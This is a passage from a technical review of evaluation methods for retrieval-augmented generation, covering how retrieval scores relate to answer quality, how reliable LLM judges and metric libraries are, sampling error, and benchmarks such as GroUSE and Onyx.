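The link also depended on how the prompt told the generator to use its passages. Ghosh and colleagues used some topics to choose the best retriever and the rest to check its answers. When the prompt asked for a well-supported answer, choosing by the stricter labels brought no benefit. When the prompt also encouraged the model to cover more distinct facts, choosing this way raised the answer score by 0.06 with one grader and 0.03 with another. A developer who rewrites the generator's prompt may therefore need to compare the retrievers again.

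A last experiment replaced the passages that GPT-4.1 considered unhelpful with better ones from further down the list, and compared the answers with those from random substitutions of the same size. Two people confirmed that GPT-4.1's filter tended to keep more useful passages. With Qwen3-30B as the grader, the share of vital nuggets covered was 0.03 higher than with random substitutions, but there was no difference when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers.

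### Answers after a degraded search

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that the quality of approximate nearest-neighbour search can fall a long way without harming the answers. This kind of search finds similar embeddings without comparing the query with every passage. In this field, "recall" means the share of the truly nearest passages that the search finds. It doesn't involve gold documents, and a passage can be among the ten nearest without being useful.

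They artificially lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 and had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions using ten passages at each level. At 0.4, four of the ten nearest passages remained, and the next nearest, starting with the eleventh, replaced the other six. The table gives the range of scores across all recall levels for the three datasets with human-written answers, each with 200 questions.

| Dataset | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | Model's grade out of 10 |
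|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.52–0.55 | 0.75–0.76 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 0.51–0.53 | 0.76 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 0.75–0.76 | 0.80 | 8.66–8.73 |

Embedding similarity and BERTScore are too insensitive to factual errors to support the paper's conclusion that searches with low recall can produce answers of identical quality. Getting a month wrong lowers an answer's score only slightly on either metric, and BERTScore tracked human judgements of correctness poorly in tests by Adlakha and colleagues.

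The model's grade could in principle catch such errors, but an average above 9 out of 10 on HotpotQA is suspiciously high for a model with 8 billion parameters, since many of the questions require facts from two articles. In a separate test by Jonah and colleagues, four newer or stronger models averaged 49% on HotpotQA questions that required following a link between articles, though they read three passages instead of ten. A grader that gives nearly every answer a 9 can't detect much of a decline. Marking each answer right or wrong would have been a better test, and a run with no passages would have shown whether these scores can fall at all.

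Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis propose replacing recall with a score based on how much further away the substitute passages are than the true nearest passages. This score stayed above 0.93 throughout, so it matched the flat answer scores far better than recall did, but any nearly constant score would also match them.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that swapping a passage for one almost as close to the query often does no harm, because several passages may contain the same fact or neither passage may matter. If the leave-policy search had returned a canteen menu instead of the parking notice, recall of the nearest passages would have dropped without affecting the table. Losing the Lisbon policy would have lowered recall by the same amount, but it would also have removed two facts from the table.

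Average recall hides this difference because an average can conceal a minority of questions on which the search fails badly. The paper cites work by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average recall gave answers of noticeably different quality.

### Whether all the evidence arrived

Jonah and colleagues took a more direct approach with four sets of questions. They split each set by whether the retriever found every gold source, and pooled the answers of four generators. The first row repeats the HotpotQA result given earlier.

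| Question set | Questions | All evidence found | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, linked articles | 50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 50 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Computer-science papers, across papers | 50 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Scanned scientific pages | 30 | 0.57 | 0 |

Accuracy was higher with complete evidence in every set, but the gap varied from 24 to 63 points. Many answers were correct despite incomplete evidence, whether through memory, guesswork or help from an unlabelled passage. Guessing is easiest on comparison questions, which often offer only two options.

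Jonah and colleagues contrast the zero in the last row with the high figures for well-known public documents, and suggest that models remember those documents. The zero is weak evidence for this. Judging from the published accuracies, retrieval was incomplete for only three of the 30 questions, so the zero is based on 12 answers. The 0.57 in the same row shows that the generators often failed even when they had the right page.

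A question whose sources are hard to find may also be hard to answer, so the split alone doesn't prove that missing evidence causes the errors. The added passages described earlier, which came from articles mentioning the same people or things, are a better test. On the linked-article questions, they raised the share with complete evidence by 24 points. If completeness were all that mattered, the 63-point gap would imply an accuracy gain of about 15 points. Accuracy actually rose 17 points, from 49% to 66%.

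On the questions across computer-science papers, the share with complete evidence rose by 22 points. That implies an accuracy gain of about 6 points, but accuracy rose by 13, partly because answers improved even where a gold source was still missing. A retrieval score that counts only gold sources would have understated the benefit.

A generator can also receive the answer and not use it. *DOTRAG* (2026) tests questions whose answers are lists of entities, such as people or papers, and compares the share of the correct entities that appears in the search results with the share that appears in the answer. On three sets of simple questions, plain similarity search had the highest retrieval recall of the methods compared, but the answers contained only 67%, 64% and 37% of the correct entities, less than the search results did. The answers' F1 was still much higher than the retrieval F1, because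 the generator left out most of the irrelevant entities.

### Passages that mislead

Retrieval precision counts all irrelevant passages equally, although some are far more harmful than others. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) measures this harm by giving a model a question and a single irrelevant passage, and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

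distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model replies "NO-RESPONSE"

They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. They then placed a distractor of one kind or the other beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. For four of the seven models, the table gives the percentage accuracy with the gold passage alone and the points lost by adding each kind of distractor.

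| Model | Gold passage only | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

A search that returned the gold passage and one distractor would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, whether the distractor was hard or weak. Yet across the seven models, accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower with the hard distractor. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentions a common but false belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and a small Falcon model answered with that film.

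Better retrievers can make this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages ranked near the top of the list were more distracting than those lower down, and that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. The reranker may still be worth using because it also brings more relevant passages to the top. The added distraction partly offsets that gain, but the retrieval score reflects only the gain.

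All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist distractors better. Training can improve this resistance. After Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on hard distractors, its accuracy on held-out questions from Natural Questions rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, on a test that included many cases with no relevant passage. How much a distractor hurts accuracy therefore depends partly on the generator, so a link between retrieval scores and answer quality measured with one generator may not hold for another.

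A passage can also look almost identical to the right one but lack the answer, and a retriever that matches topic and wording could easily rank it just as highly. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) altered gold passages from financial, economic and policy documents, either by deleting the answer or by keeping it and changing the wording. A model passed if it answered correctly whenever it could, from the passage or from memory, and otherwise said that the information was missing. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 on altered documents, compared with 0.65 when the documents were intact and the question was altered. Seven of the nine models scored lowest on altered documents, and the other two scored lowest on the third component, ordinary search results.

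### Repeated facts and repeated searches

Retrieval scores predict answer quality less well when documents repeat one another, because repetition raises a relevance score without adding anything to the answer. Samuel and colleagues' correlations across individual questions provide some evidence for this. They scored the same fact labels with alpha-nDCG and with ordinary nDCG, which, unlike alpha-nDCG, gives full credit for repetition. Alpha-nDCG correlated more strongly with coverage in all seven comparisons, by margins from 0.002 to 0.17.

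The retriever's score on the original query also matters less when a pipeline searches repeatedly, because it can recover from a poor first result by writing new queries. The table gives the average coverage of the report answers over the 15 set-ups, alongside the result with plain keyword search, the weakest retriever.

| Pipeline | Average coverage | With keyword search only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.45 |
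| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Bullet List | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| LangGraph | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Bullet List with keyword search covered slightly more than GPT-Researcher with one query did on average, so ten queries compensated for a poor retriever. LangGraph depended less on the retriever than GPT-Researcher with one query, but its average coverage was the lowest of the four, so a weak correlation doesn't mean a pipeline is good. Extra queries also don't always weaken the correlation. Bullet List had the highest system-level correlations on the short questions. Samuel and colleagues think its ten queries for these were mostly rewordings of the original, because a short question has few separate aspects to search for.

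The retrieval score in these comparisons also measures a search that the pipeline may barely have used. The score covers the first 20 results for the original query, but Bullet List reads the top five results for each of ten other queries, and LangGraph chooses later queries after reading earlier results. The low correlations could mean that retrieval matters less in such systems, or that the score was computed on the wrong documents. Scoring the documents each pipeline read would help distinguish between these explanations.

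## How far the judges and metrics can be trusted

Researchers test a metric mainly by comparing its scores with people's scores for the same answers, or by planting a known fault in an answer and checking whether the metric detects it.

### Agreement beyond chance

A metric can agree with human judgments most of the time without distinguishing faulty responses from sound ones. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the sources only partly answer, used RAGAS to identify responses with an unsupported or added claim. RAGAS flagged all 20 responses, and the author found such a claim in 15 of them, so the two agreed on 75%.

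Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Here it is also 75%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can also be near zero when almost every item is sound. In the *ragR* experiment on a social media policy brief, the judge and two people agreed on 93% of 175 verdicts about whether the retrieved text supported a claim, but kappa was −0.01. The paper calls this agreement very strong because another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.93. AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. High raw agreement may be enough to estimate the share of supported claims. But the judge and the people seldom picked the same unsupported claims, so the judge would be little help in finding them. The two people had a kappa of 0.62 with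 each other, so agreement beyond chance was possible.

### Brabant's test of four libraries

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared human scores with metrics from four software libraries: RAGAS, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. The tested system, at the French telecoms company Orange, answered questions in French from 479 business documents and passed the top five passages to GPT-3.5. Employees wrote 96 questions with reference answers and marked the exact text that each answer required. For 15 questions, the documents contained no answer.

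Two evaluators scored each response from 1 to 5. A factual, relevant response with the right amount of detail earned 5, a partly correct response or a needless "I don't know" earned 3, and an off-topic response earned 1. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, which is roughly the highest we can expect from an automatic metric.

RAGChecker's metrics correlated very strongly with the human scores, especially its recall, which is the share of the gold answer's claims that the response contains. METEOR, an older word-matching score, also correlated surprisingly well. Faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly, as expected, because they measure whether the sources support the response, not whether it agrees with the gold answer. The human scale combines correctness, completeness and relevance, so the study doesn't show which of the three a successful metric measures.

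Brabant also tested retrieval metrics against true recall, the share of the marked words that appeared in the five retrieved passages. DeepEval's contextual precision had a correlation above 0.5 with recall, although it doesn't use the marked text. The RAGAS metrics that don't use a language model did very poorly. They count the character changes needed to turn one text into another, which is meaningless when one text is much longer than the other.

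Oddly, several retrieval metrics correlated more strongly with the human scores for the answers than with true recall. RAGChecker's claim recall is the share of the gold answer's claims found in the retrieved passages. Its correlation with the answer scores was close to 0.7, compared with only 0.35 for true recall. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.58 to 0.79 and 0.16 to 0.51, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

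Brabant suggests that, besides retrieval, claim recall reflects how easy the question is, or how easily a model can extract the answer from the passages. Differences in difficulty can produce a high correlation on their own, as in the invented example of two retrievers, but a metric that measured only difficulty would give every system the same score.

Part of the gap may instead come from unmarked passages that contain the right fact, which count towards claim recall but not true recall.

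A study of one system can't separate these explanations. Brabant recommends including at least two systems in such tests. Researchers can then measure the correlation across systems for each question and average the results, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. Until such tests are done, a poor correlation is a good reason to reject a metric for judging overall answer quality, but a strong one isn't enough to accept it.

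### Unit tests with planted faults

Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, tested judges on small variations of the same answer. They identified seven ways in which a grounded answer can fail:

1. It contains irrelevant information.
2. It answers a question that the documents cannot answer.
3. It omits relevant information from the documents.
4. It wrongly says that the documents lack the answer.
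5. It rightly declines to answer but adds unrelated information.
6. A citation is missing or wrong.
7. It distorts a document or makes an unsupported claim.

The team wrote 16 test cases for each of nine questions, 144 in total. Seven of the 16 are sound answers that deserve full marks, even though some repeat absurd statements from the documents. The other nine contain faults. Each test specifies the acceptable scores on the measures that apply. For example, an answer with one wrong citation should get 0 for faithfulness but 5 out of 5 for relevance and completeness.

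RAGAS and DeepEval, with GPT-4 as the judge, failed many of the tests. The two tools define faithfulness similarly, but their results differed widely because their prompts differ. Muller and colleagues then wrote their own prompts and tried them on 11 judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and several open models. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on GPT-4's evaluations. The table shows the percentage of tests that some of these judges passed. The first column is an average over six measures.

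| Judge | All measures | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.2 | 92.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 83.2 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 81.4 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 63.9 | 73.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.7 | 61.1 | 72.2 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 55.0 | 25.0 | 72.2 |

The faithfulness figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because only three of the 16 cases contain a faithfulness fault. A judge that never detected one could still pass 81% of the faithfulness tests.

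A judge's scores can also correlate well with GPT-4's even if the judge fails many tests. On 200 other answers, the completeness scores from Prometheus 2, a version of Mixtral trained for evaluation, had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral. Yet Prometheus passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%. A judge that ranks answers correctly can still fail the tests if it gives a perfect answer 4 and a needless refusal 2, because the tests require 5 and 1. The format may also be part of the problem, since Prometheus was trained to give scores from 1 to 5, but the tests also require it to recognise when a measure doesn't apply.

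### Newer judges

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors to test GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one fact throughout the passages for a question, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. The three models wrote answers from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages without being told what had changed.

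On the 275 questions that passed validation, the judges flagged 84.6% of answers that adopted the false value and 66.7% of those that gave both values. Newer judges still miss plain contradictions, and they miss more when the correct value is also present. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and confirmed none as false alarms, often because the judge had found a different error.

On average, the judges were 0.5 points less likely to catch an error in an answer from their own model, which is within the margin of error. Gemini, however, was 6.0 points more likely than the other judges to catch errors in its own answers. GPT and Grok were almost 4 points less likely to catch errors in theirs, but those differences were within the margin of error.

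The prompt can affect a judge's accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.6% with a basic prompt to 82.3% with a long one, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 100% to 98%.

### Which qualities are easier to judge

Miao and colleagues had two experts label 150 cases from the China Mobile benchmark, 50 for each type of verdict, and settle their disagreements. They compared these labels with the verdicts of their judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking.

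| Verdict | Kappa between experts | Kappa between judge and experts | Judge's raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows every rule | 0.73 | 0.68 | 86% |
| Answer properly declines | 0.87 | 0.71 | 87% |
| Answer recognises a conflict | 0.96 | 0.93 | 91% |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.77 | 88% |

At least one figure for conflicts must be wrong, because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. At 91% agreement, kappa would be about 0.82 if the labels were evenly split. The ranking of the three verdicts by agreement is still plausible, since the experts also agreed most about conflicts and least about rules. A conflict is either mentioned or not, whereas a single borderline formatting rule can change the verdict on a whole answer.

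Adherence scores also varied most when Miao and colleagues changed the judge. Under two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third of four models for the share of rules it met, but under another it ranked first.

Correctness can be very easy or very hard to judge. In the retail study by Choi and colleagues, three people labelled 2,500 answers with almost no disagreement, and two independent judges agreed almost perfectly with the study's main judge on all 16,800 answers. Most of those answers were values such as numbers, dates or names. Agreement was much lower in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which studied an assistant that explains policy to students. The kappa between GPT-5.4 and people was only 0.14 for correctness, compared with 0.40 for support in the sources. GPT-5.4's correctness scores were too high, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24 from people.

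In GroUSE, 10 of the 11 judges did worst on completeness, and so did people. A judge has to identify what is missing, which is difficult without a list of required facts. Checking an answer against such a list breaks the task into smaller decisions, and the ListQA judge's decisions of this kind usually matched people's.

Even strong judges can disagree about faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers that RAGAS had already scored using GPT-5.1. With scores split at the midpoint, the two judges agreed on 78% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.35. The paper therefore relies on rankings and differences between systems instead of absolute scores.

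A judge can't measure faithfulness without the sources. The judge in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) rated faithfulness from the question and answer alone, so its scores measure how plausible the answer sounds.

A judge's relevance ratings are hard to test because most answers address the question. In two of the *ragR* experiments, people rated every answer fully relevant, while the judge gave lower ratings to 10% of the answers in one and 20% in the other. In the third, people and the judge marked down different answers.

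For broader quality ratings, low agreement between people may limit how closely an LLM judge can match them. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built on intelligence reports, GPT-5.4's overall scores had a correlation of up to 0.43 with an annotator's, while the highest correlation between two annotators was 0.42.

These studies differ in their documents, scales and judges, so they don't establish a general order of difficulty. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a system for deciding whether a RAG product is ready for release, measures the judge's agreement with people again for each new domain.

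### When one fault lowers other scores

A judge that notices the wrong Oslo date might also lower the leave-policy answer's format score, even though the employee asked for a table. Psychologists call this spillover between scores the halo effect. It is hard to detect in ordinary data because good answers are often good in several ways, so scores could be highly correlated even without it.

Tests with planted faults provide clearer evidence. In a GroUSE test about Pluto and Neptune, the answer added irrelevant facts, but the documents supported everything in it, so its faithfulness score should have been 1. RAGAS gave it 0.75. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also found that judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on one of them.

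In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, LLM judges' scores for different traits had an average correlation of 0.26 after adjusting for real differences in quality, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The study could not reliably determine whether this is worse than among human raters, because the human figures changed greatly with the method of calculation.

The usual remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint verdicts on medical answers. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of individual verdicts were the same in both modes, but only 36% of answers had the same verdicts on every criterion. As with the all-rules score, the lower figure is mostly a result of requiring every verdict to match. At 89% agreement, ten independent verdicts would all match for only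 about 30% of answers. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so the differences are not random noise. This shows that verdicts depend on the other criteria in the prompt, but not that one fault always lowers other scores.

Separate calls cost more, but they can make a weak judge much better. The original Llama 3 8B passed 69% of GroUSE's tests with separate prompts and 40% with one combined prompt. Some of the difference may come from the length and complexity of the combined prompt.

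### Sampling error

A perfect judge would still produce uncertain scores, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that users might ask. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, its standard error, the typical error due to the choice of questions, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The table applies this to a score of 60%.

| Questions | Standard error, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
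|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 39% to 81% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 50% to 70% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 56% to 64% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 58% to 62% |

Halving a score's sampling error takes four times as many questions. The Onyx benchmark has 500 questions but only 20 on completeness, so its overall score can be fairly precise while its completeness score is only a rough estimate.

Two systems that answer the same questions are easier to tell apart than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Suppose A gets 60% of 500 questions right and B gets 56%. Treating the scores as independent gives the 4-point difference a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. But if A alone is right on 40 questions, B alone is right on 20, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 440, the standard error is only 1.5 points. The difference is then 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

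More questions don't correct a biased judge. If 60% of answers are correct, but the judge rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones, the expected score is 65% however large the test. An evaluator who knows both error rates from a human-labelled sample can recover the true share:

true share = (judge's score − wrong answers accepted) ÷ (1 − correct answers rejected − wrong answers accepted)

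Here, that is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or 0.60.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so many evaluators run each question several times. This reduces only part of the error:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of questions

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated both parts by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Counting the 495 runs per model as independent questions made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The percentages apply to that benchmark, but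 the method works for question answering too.

In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested the trade-off directly on RAG. They compared two search strategies on questions that require several facts. One strategy planned its queries in advance, and the other adapted them to earlier results. They made the comparison using three designs, each of which used about 34 million tokens.

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error, in F1 points |
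|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions gave the most precise comparison, but the result was still inconclusive. Adaptive search scored 1.66 points higher, with an interval from −0.27 to 3.65. This design also needed more than twice as many search requests as the design with five answers. When Ning and colleagues included the cost of searches, they couldn't tell which of the two gave better value for money.

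Setting the generator's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random, reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but didn't make the comparison more precise.

Repeated runs are more valuable when the whole test is unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran a 95-task test of AI agents 23 times with the same configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent and the judge varied between runs, so a single run would be a poor way to compare systems with similar scores.

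Changing the judge can change the conclusion, and rerunning the same judge doesn't reveal this. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, a Dell study by Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), compared two models on 70 short support conversations. The difference between the models was not significant with GPT-4 as judge (p = 0.65), but it was with Llama 3.3 (p = 0.0005). On longer queries, the same model led significantly under both judges.

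Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes an early panel in which all three judges had to approve a test item. Two approved 99% and 92% of items and the third approved 36%, so the third judge's vote usually decided the result. Judges can also agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer grading instructions increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

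Some of the budget must therefore go to human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a judge score every answer and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Under the rule in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the share of the budget spent on human labels should equal the share of the total variance that comes from calibrating the judge against those labels. In its example of 1,000 judged prompts and 50 human labels, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance, so the next part of the budget should have gone to human labels rather than more judged prompts.

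## What a single score hides: disagreements and combined scores

The leave-policy answer gets a zero for correctness and a perfect score on another measure. A pass/fail judge grades correctness here, and it fails the answer because the Oslo date contradicts the gold answer.

| Measure | Score | What it suggests about the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | Something needs fixing, but not where |
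| Completeness | 0.83 | One of the six facts is missing or wrong |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | The generator kept to its documents, so leave that part alone |
| Per-rule adherence | 0.5 | Change the prompt so that answers cite their documents |
| Retrieval F1 | 0.67 | Find the missing gold document |

The plain average is 0.60. If the system added citations and nothing else changed, the average would rise to 0.70, but the employee would still get the wrong date. If the retriever returned the amendment instead of the parking notice, and the generator used it, the average would rise to 0.88 and the employee would get the correct date.

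### From score patterns to causes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for tracing wrong answers to their cause. The rule starts with context recall, the share of the required facts that the retrieved text contains. If recall is low, the rule attributes the error to the retriever, whatever the faithfulness score. If recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, it attributes the error to the generator. If both are adequate, the gold answer or the judge may be wrong, and a person should check them. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, the rule identified the planted cause in 91% of cases.

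The rule's result depends on the cut-off for adequate context recall. Context recall for the leave-policy answer is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.9, the rule correctly identifies the retriever as the problem, but with 0.8, someone would look for a mistake in the gold answer, which has none.

The retriever and the generator can also fail at once. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, reports near-zero word-overlap scores for a RAG system, which didn't show the cause of the failure. The system's RAGAS scores were 73% for context precision, 36% for context recall and 13% for faithfulness. The paper attributes the failure mainly to the generator, whereas under the rule above, the low recall would point to the retriever. The paper's explanation is plausible because the generator was a small model with no training for the task, but the scores alone aren't enough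 to confirm it.

A rerun can help show whether missing evidence caused a wrong answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail when Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a procedure that first checks whether the system obtained the evidence it needed. If not, a judge decides whether the queries were poor or the search failed despite good ones. The procedure also reruns the model with only the gold evidence, because a system that lacked the evidence might have failed even with it. If the leave-policy generator gave the right Oslo date when it had all four gold documents, the developer could repair the search and leave the generator unchanged.

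The table lists common patterns, with a check for each.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low recall, high faithfulness, wrong answers | The search missed a document, and the generator followed the others | Rerun the generator with the gold documents |
| High recall, low faithfulness, wrong answers | The generator added or distorted facts | Rerun with only the gold documents and see whether the errors persist |
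| High recall, high faithfulness, wrong answers | A misleading source, a bad gold answer or a judge's mistake | Have a person compare the answer, source and gold answer |
| Low recall, correct answers | Unlabelled documents, or facts from training | Judge the retrieved passages, then rerun with no documents |
| Correct but incomplete answers | The search missed facts, or the generator left them out | Count the missing facts that appear in the retrieved text |
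| Recall rises, accuracy does not | The model ignored the new documents, or others distracted it | Read the log, then rerun with fewer documents |
| F1 falls, accuracy rises | A longer list, with few gold documents per question | Compare recall, and compare F1 only at the same k |
| Correct answers, low adherence | The model ignored rules, or the rules conflict | Score each rule separately and look for contradictions |
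| High faithfulness, many refusals | The system is too cautious | Count refusals on answerable questions |

Choosing the wrong repair can fail to improve accuracy at all. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), when the first search had missed the needed passage, searching again raised accuracy by 8.6% or 25.3%, depending on the method. When the system already had the gold passage but it lacked the needed fact, accuracy fell by 0.5% after another search.

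Measuring what agents do between searching and answering can explain why better recall didn't help. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two agents a wrong hint and increased the search results from five to 20. Recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). The agents opened a gold page no more often with 20 results than with five, so many of the extra gold documents probably went unread.

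Small models may also answer less accurately when given more retrieved records. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), increasing the number of retrieved records from 50 to 100 raised recall from 57.0% to 64.8%, but a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25.0% to 22.2%.

Labels on the questions can further narrow down why an answer is wrong. *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG* (Narita, Peng and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 100 questions by how hard it is to find the evidence, to read its layout and to reason from it, and by how precisely the answer must identify its source. One question asks how aviation and satellite communications differ in three respects. The evidence is in one small part of a complicated figure, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from misreading the figure than from a failed search. With only 100 questions, though, scores for particular combinations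 of labels would have large sampling errors.

### The Onyx benchmark

The same disagreement can affect comparisons between whole systems, as the Onyx benchmark illustrates. Its 511,962 documents belong to an invented AI company called Redwood Inference. About 56% are Slack threads and 24% are emails. The rest are tickets, shared files, sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews and wiki pages.

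A language model wrote all the documents. When Sun and colleagues gave the model only a company profile, more than 40% of the 100 documents it wrote were very similar to another one. They therefore divided most of the collection into narrow topics of at most 500 documents each. For a smaller core, the model could read other documents from the same project as it wrote, so these documents refer to shared meetings and decisions. The team then misfiled 8% of the collection and added near-duplicates with changed facts, on which they based the questions about conflicting information.

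The benchmark has 500 questions and four separate scores. The correctness judge accepts extra detail but rejects an answer that contradicts the gold answer or gets a quantity wrong. For completeness, a judge checks each required fact separately, and the correctness judge doesn't receive the list of facts. The other two scores, document recall and the number of irrelevant documents, cover the 470 questions that have gold documents.

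Completeness partly measures correctness on 50 questions that involve conflicting information or narrow conditions. For these questions, the fact list also includes errors that the answer must avoid, such as describing the wrong database.

The baselines are the same keyword search, vector search and file-exploring agent that the team used to check the gold documents.

| System | Correctness | Completeness | Document recall | Irrelevant documents per question |
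|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 68.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 9.0 |
| Vector search | 51.4% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 9.3 |
| Agent | 60.6% | 61.1% | 55.8% | 2.0 |

Keyword search beats vector search on all four measures, so any weighted average would put it ahead. It also beats the agent on correctness and recall, but it scores lower on completeness and returns more irrelevant documents. The extra irrelevant documents are largely due to its fixed list of ten.

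Keyword search's correct answers contained at most 81% of the required facts on average (0.560 completeness ÷ 0.688 correctness), a figure that assumes its wrong answers contained none. Many of its answers were therefore right on the main point but left something out. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent does well because it can explore nearby files once it finds a relevant one. This can take up to ten minutes per question, compared with a few seconds for the other two.

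On the 20 questions that require every relevant document, the agent had higher recall than keyword search (59.0% versus 46.5% of the gold documents) but answered one fewer question correctly (seven versus eight). A difference of one question is too small to show which is better.

### How correctness can exceed recall

All three baselines score higher on correctness than on recall, even though a correct answer would seem to require finding the right documents. This is partly because the two scores cover different questions. Correctness includes the 30 questions without gold documents, and every baseline got full marks on the 20 of these that the collection can't answer. The results are published by question type, so readers can leave those 30 out.

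| Measure | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all 500 questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Correctness, 470 questions | 67.9% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| Document recall, same 470 | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |

Correctness for keyword search is now slightly below recall, but the gap for the other two is still about three points. Sun and colleagues give three reasons: documents outside the gold set can contain the same facts, an answer can be correct without all of its gold documents, and several gold documents may state the same fact.

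The last two reasons can't apply to the 125 "semantic" questions, which avoid the wording of the source and have one gold document each. The agent answered 53 of the 125 correctly but returned the gold document for only 37 of the 125, so it gave at least 16 correct answers without returning that document. Another document may have contained the answer, or the agent may have read the gold document without including it in its final list. The judge may have been too lenient. The agent is unlikely to have answered from memory because the company is invented.

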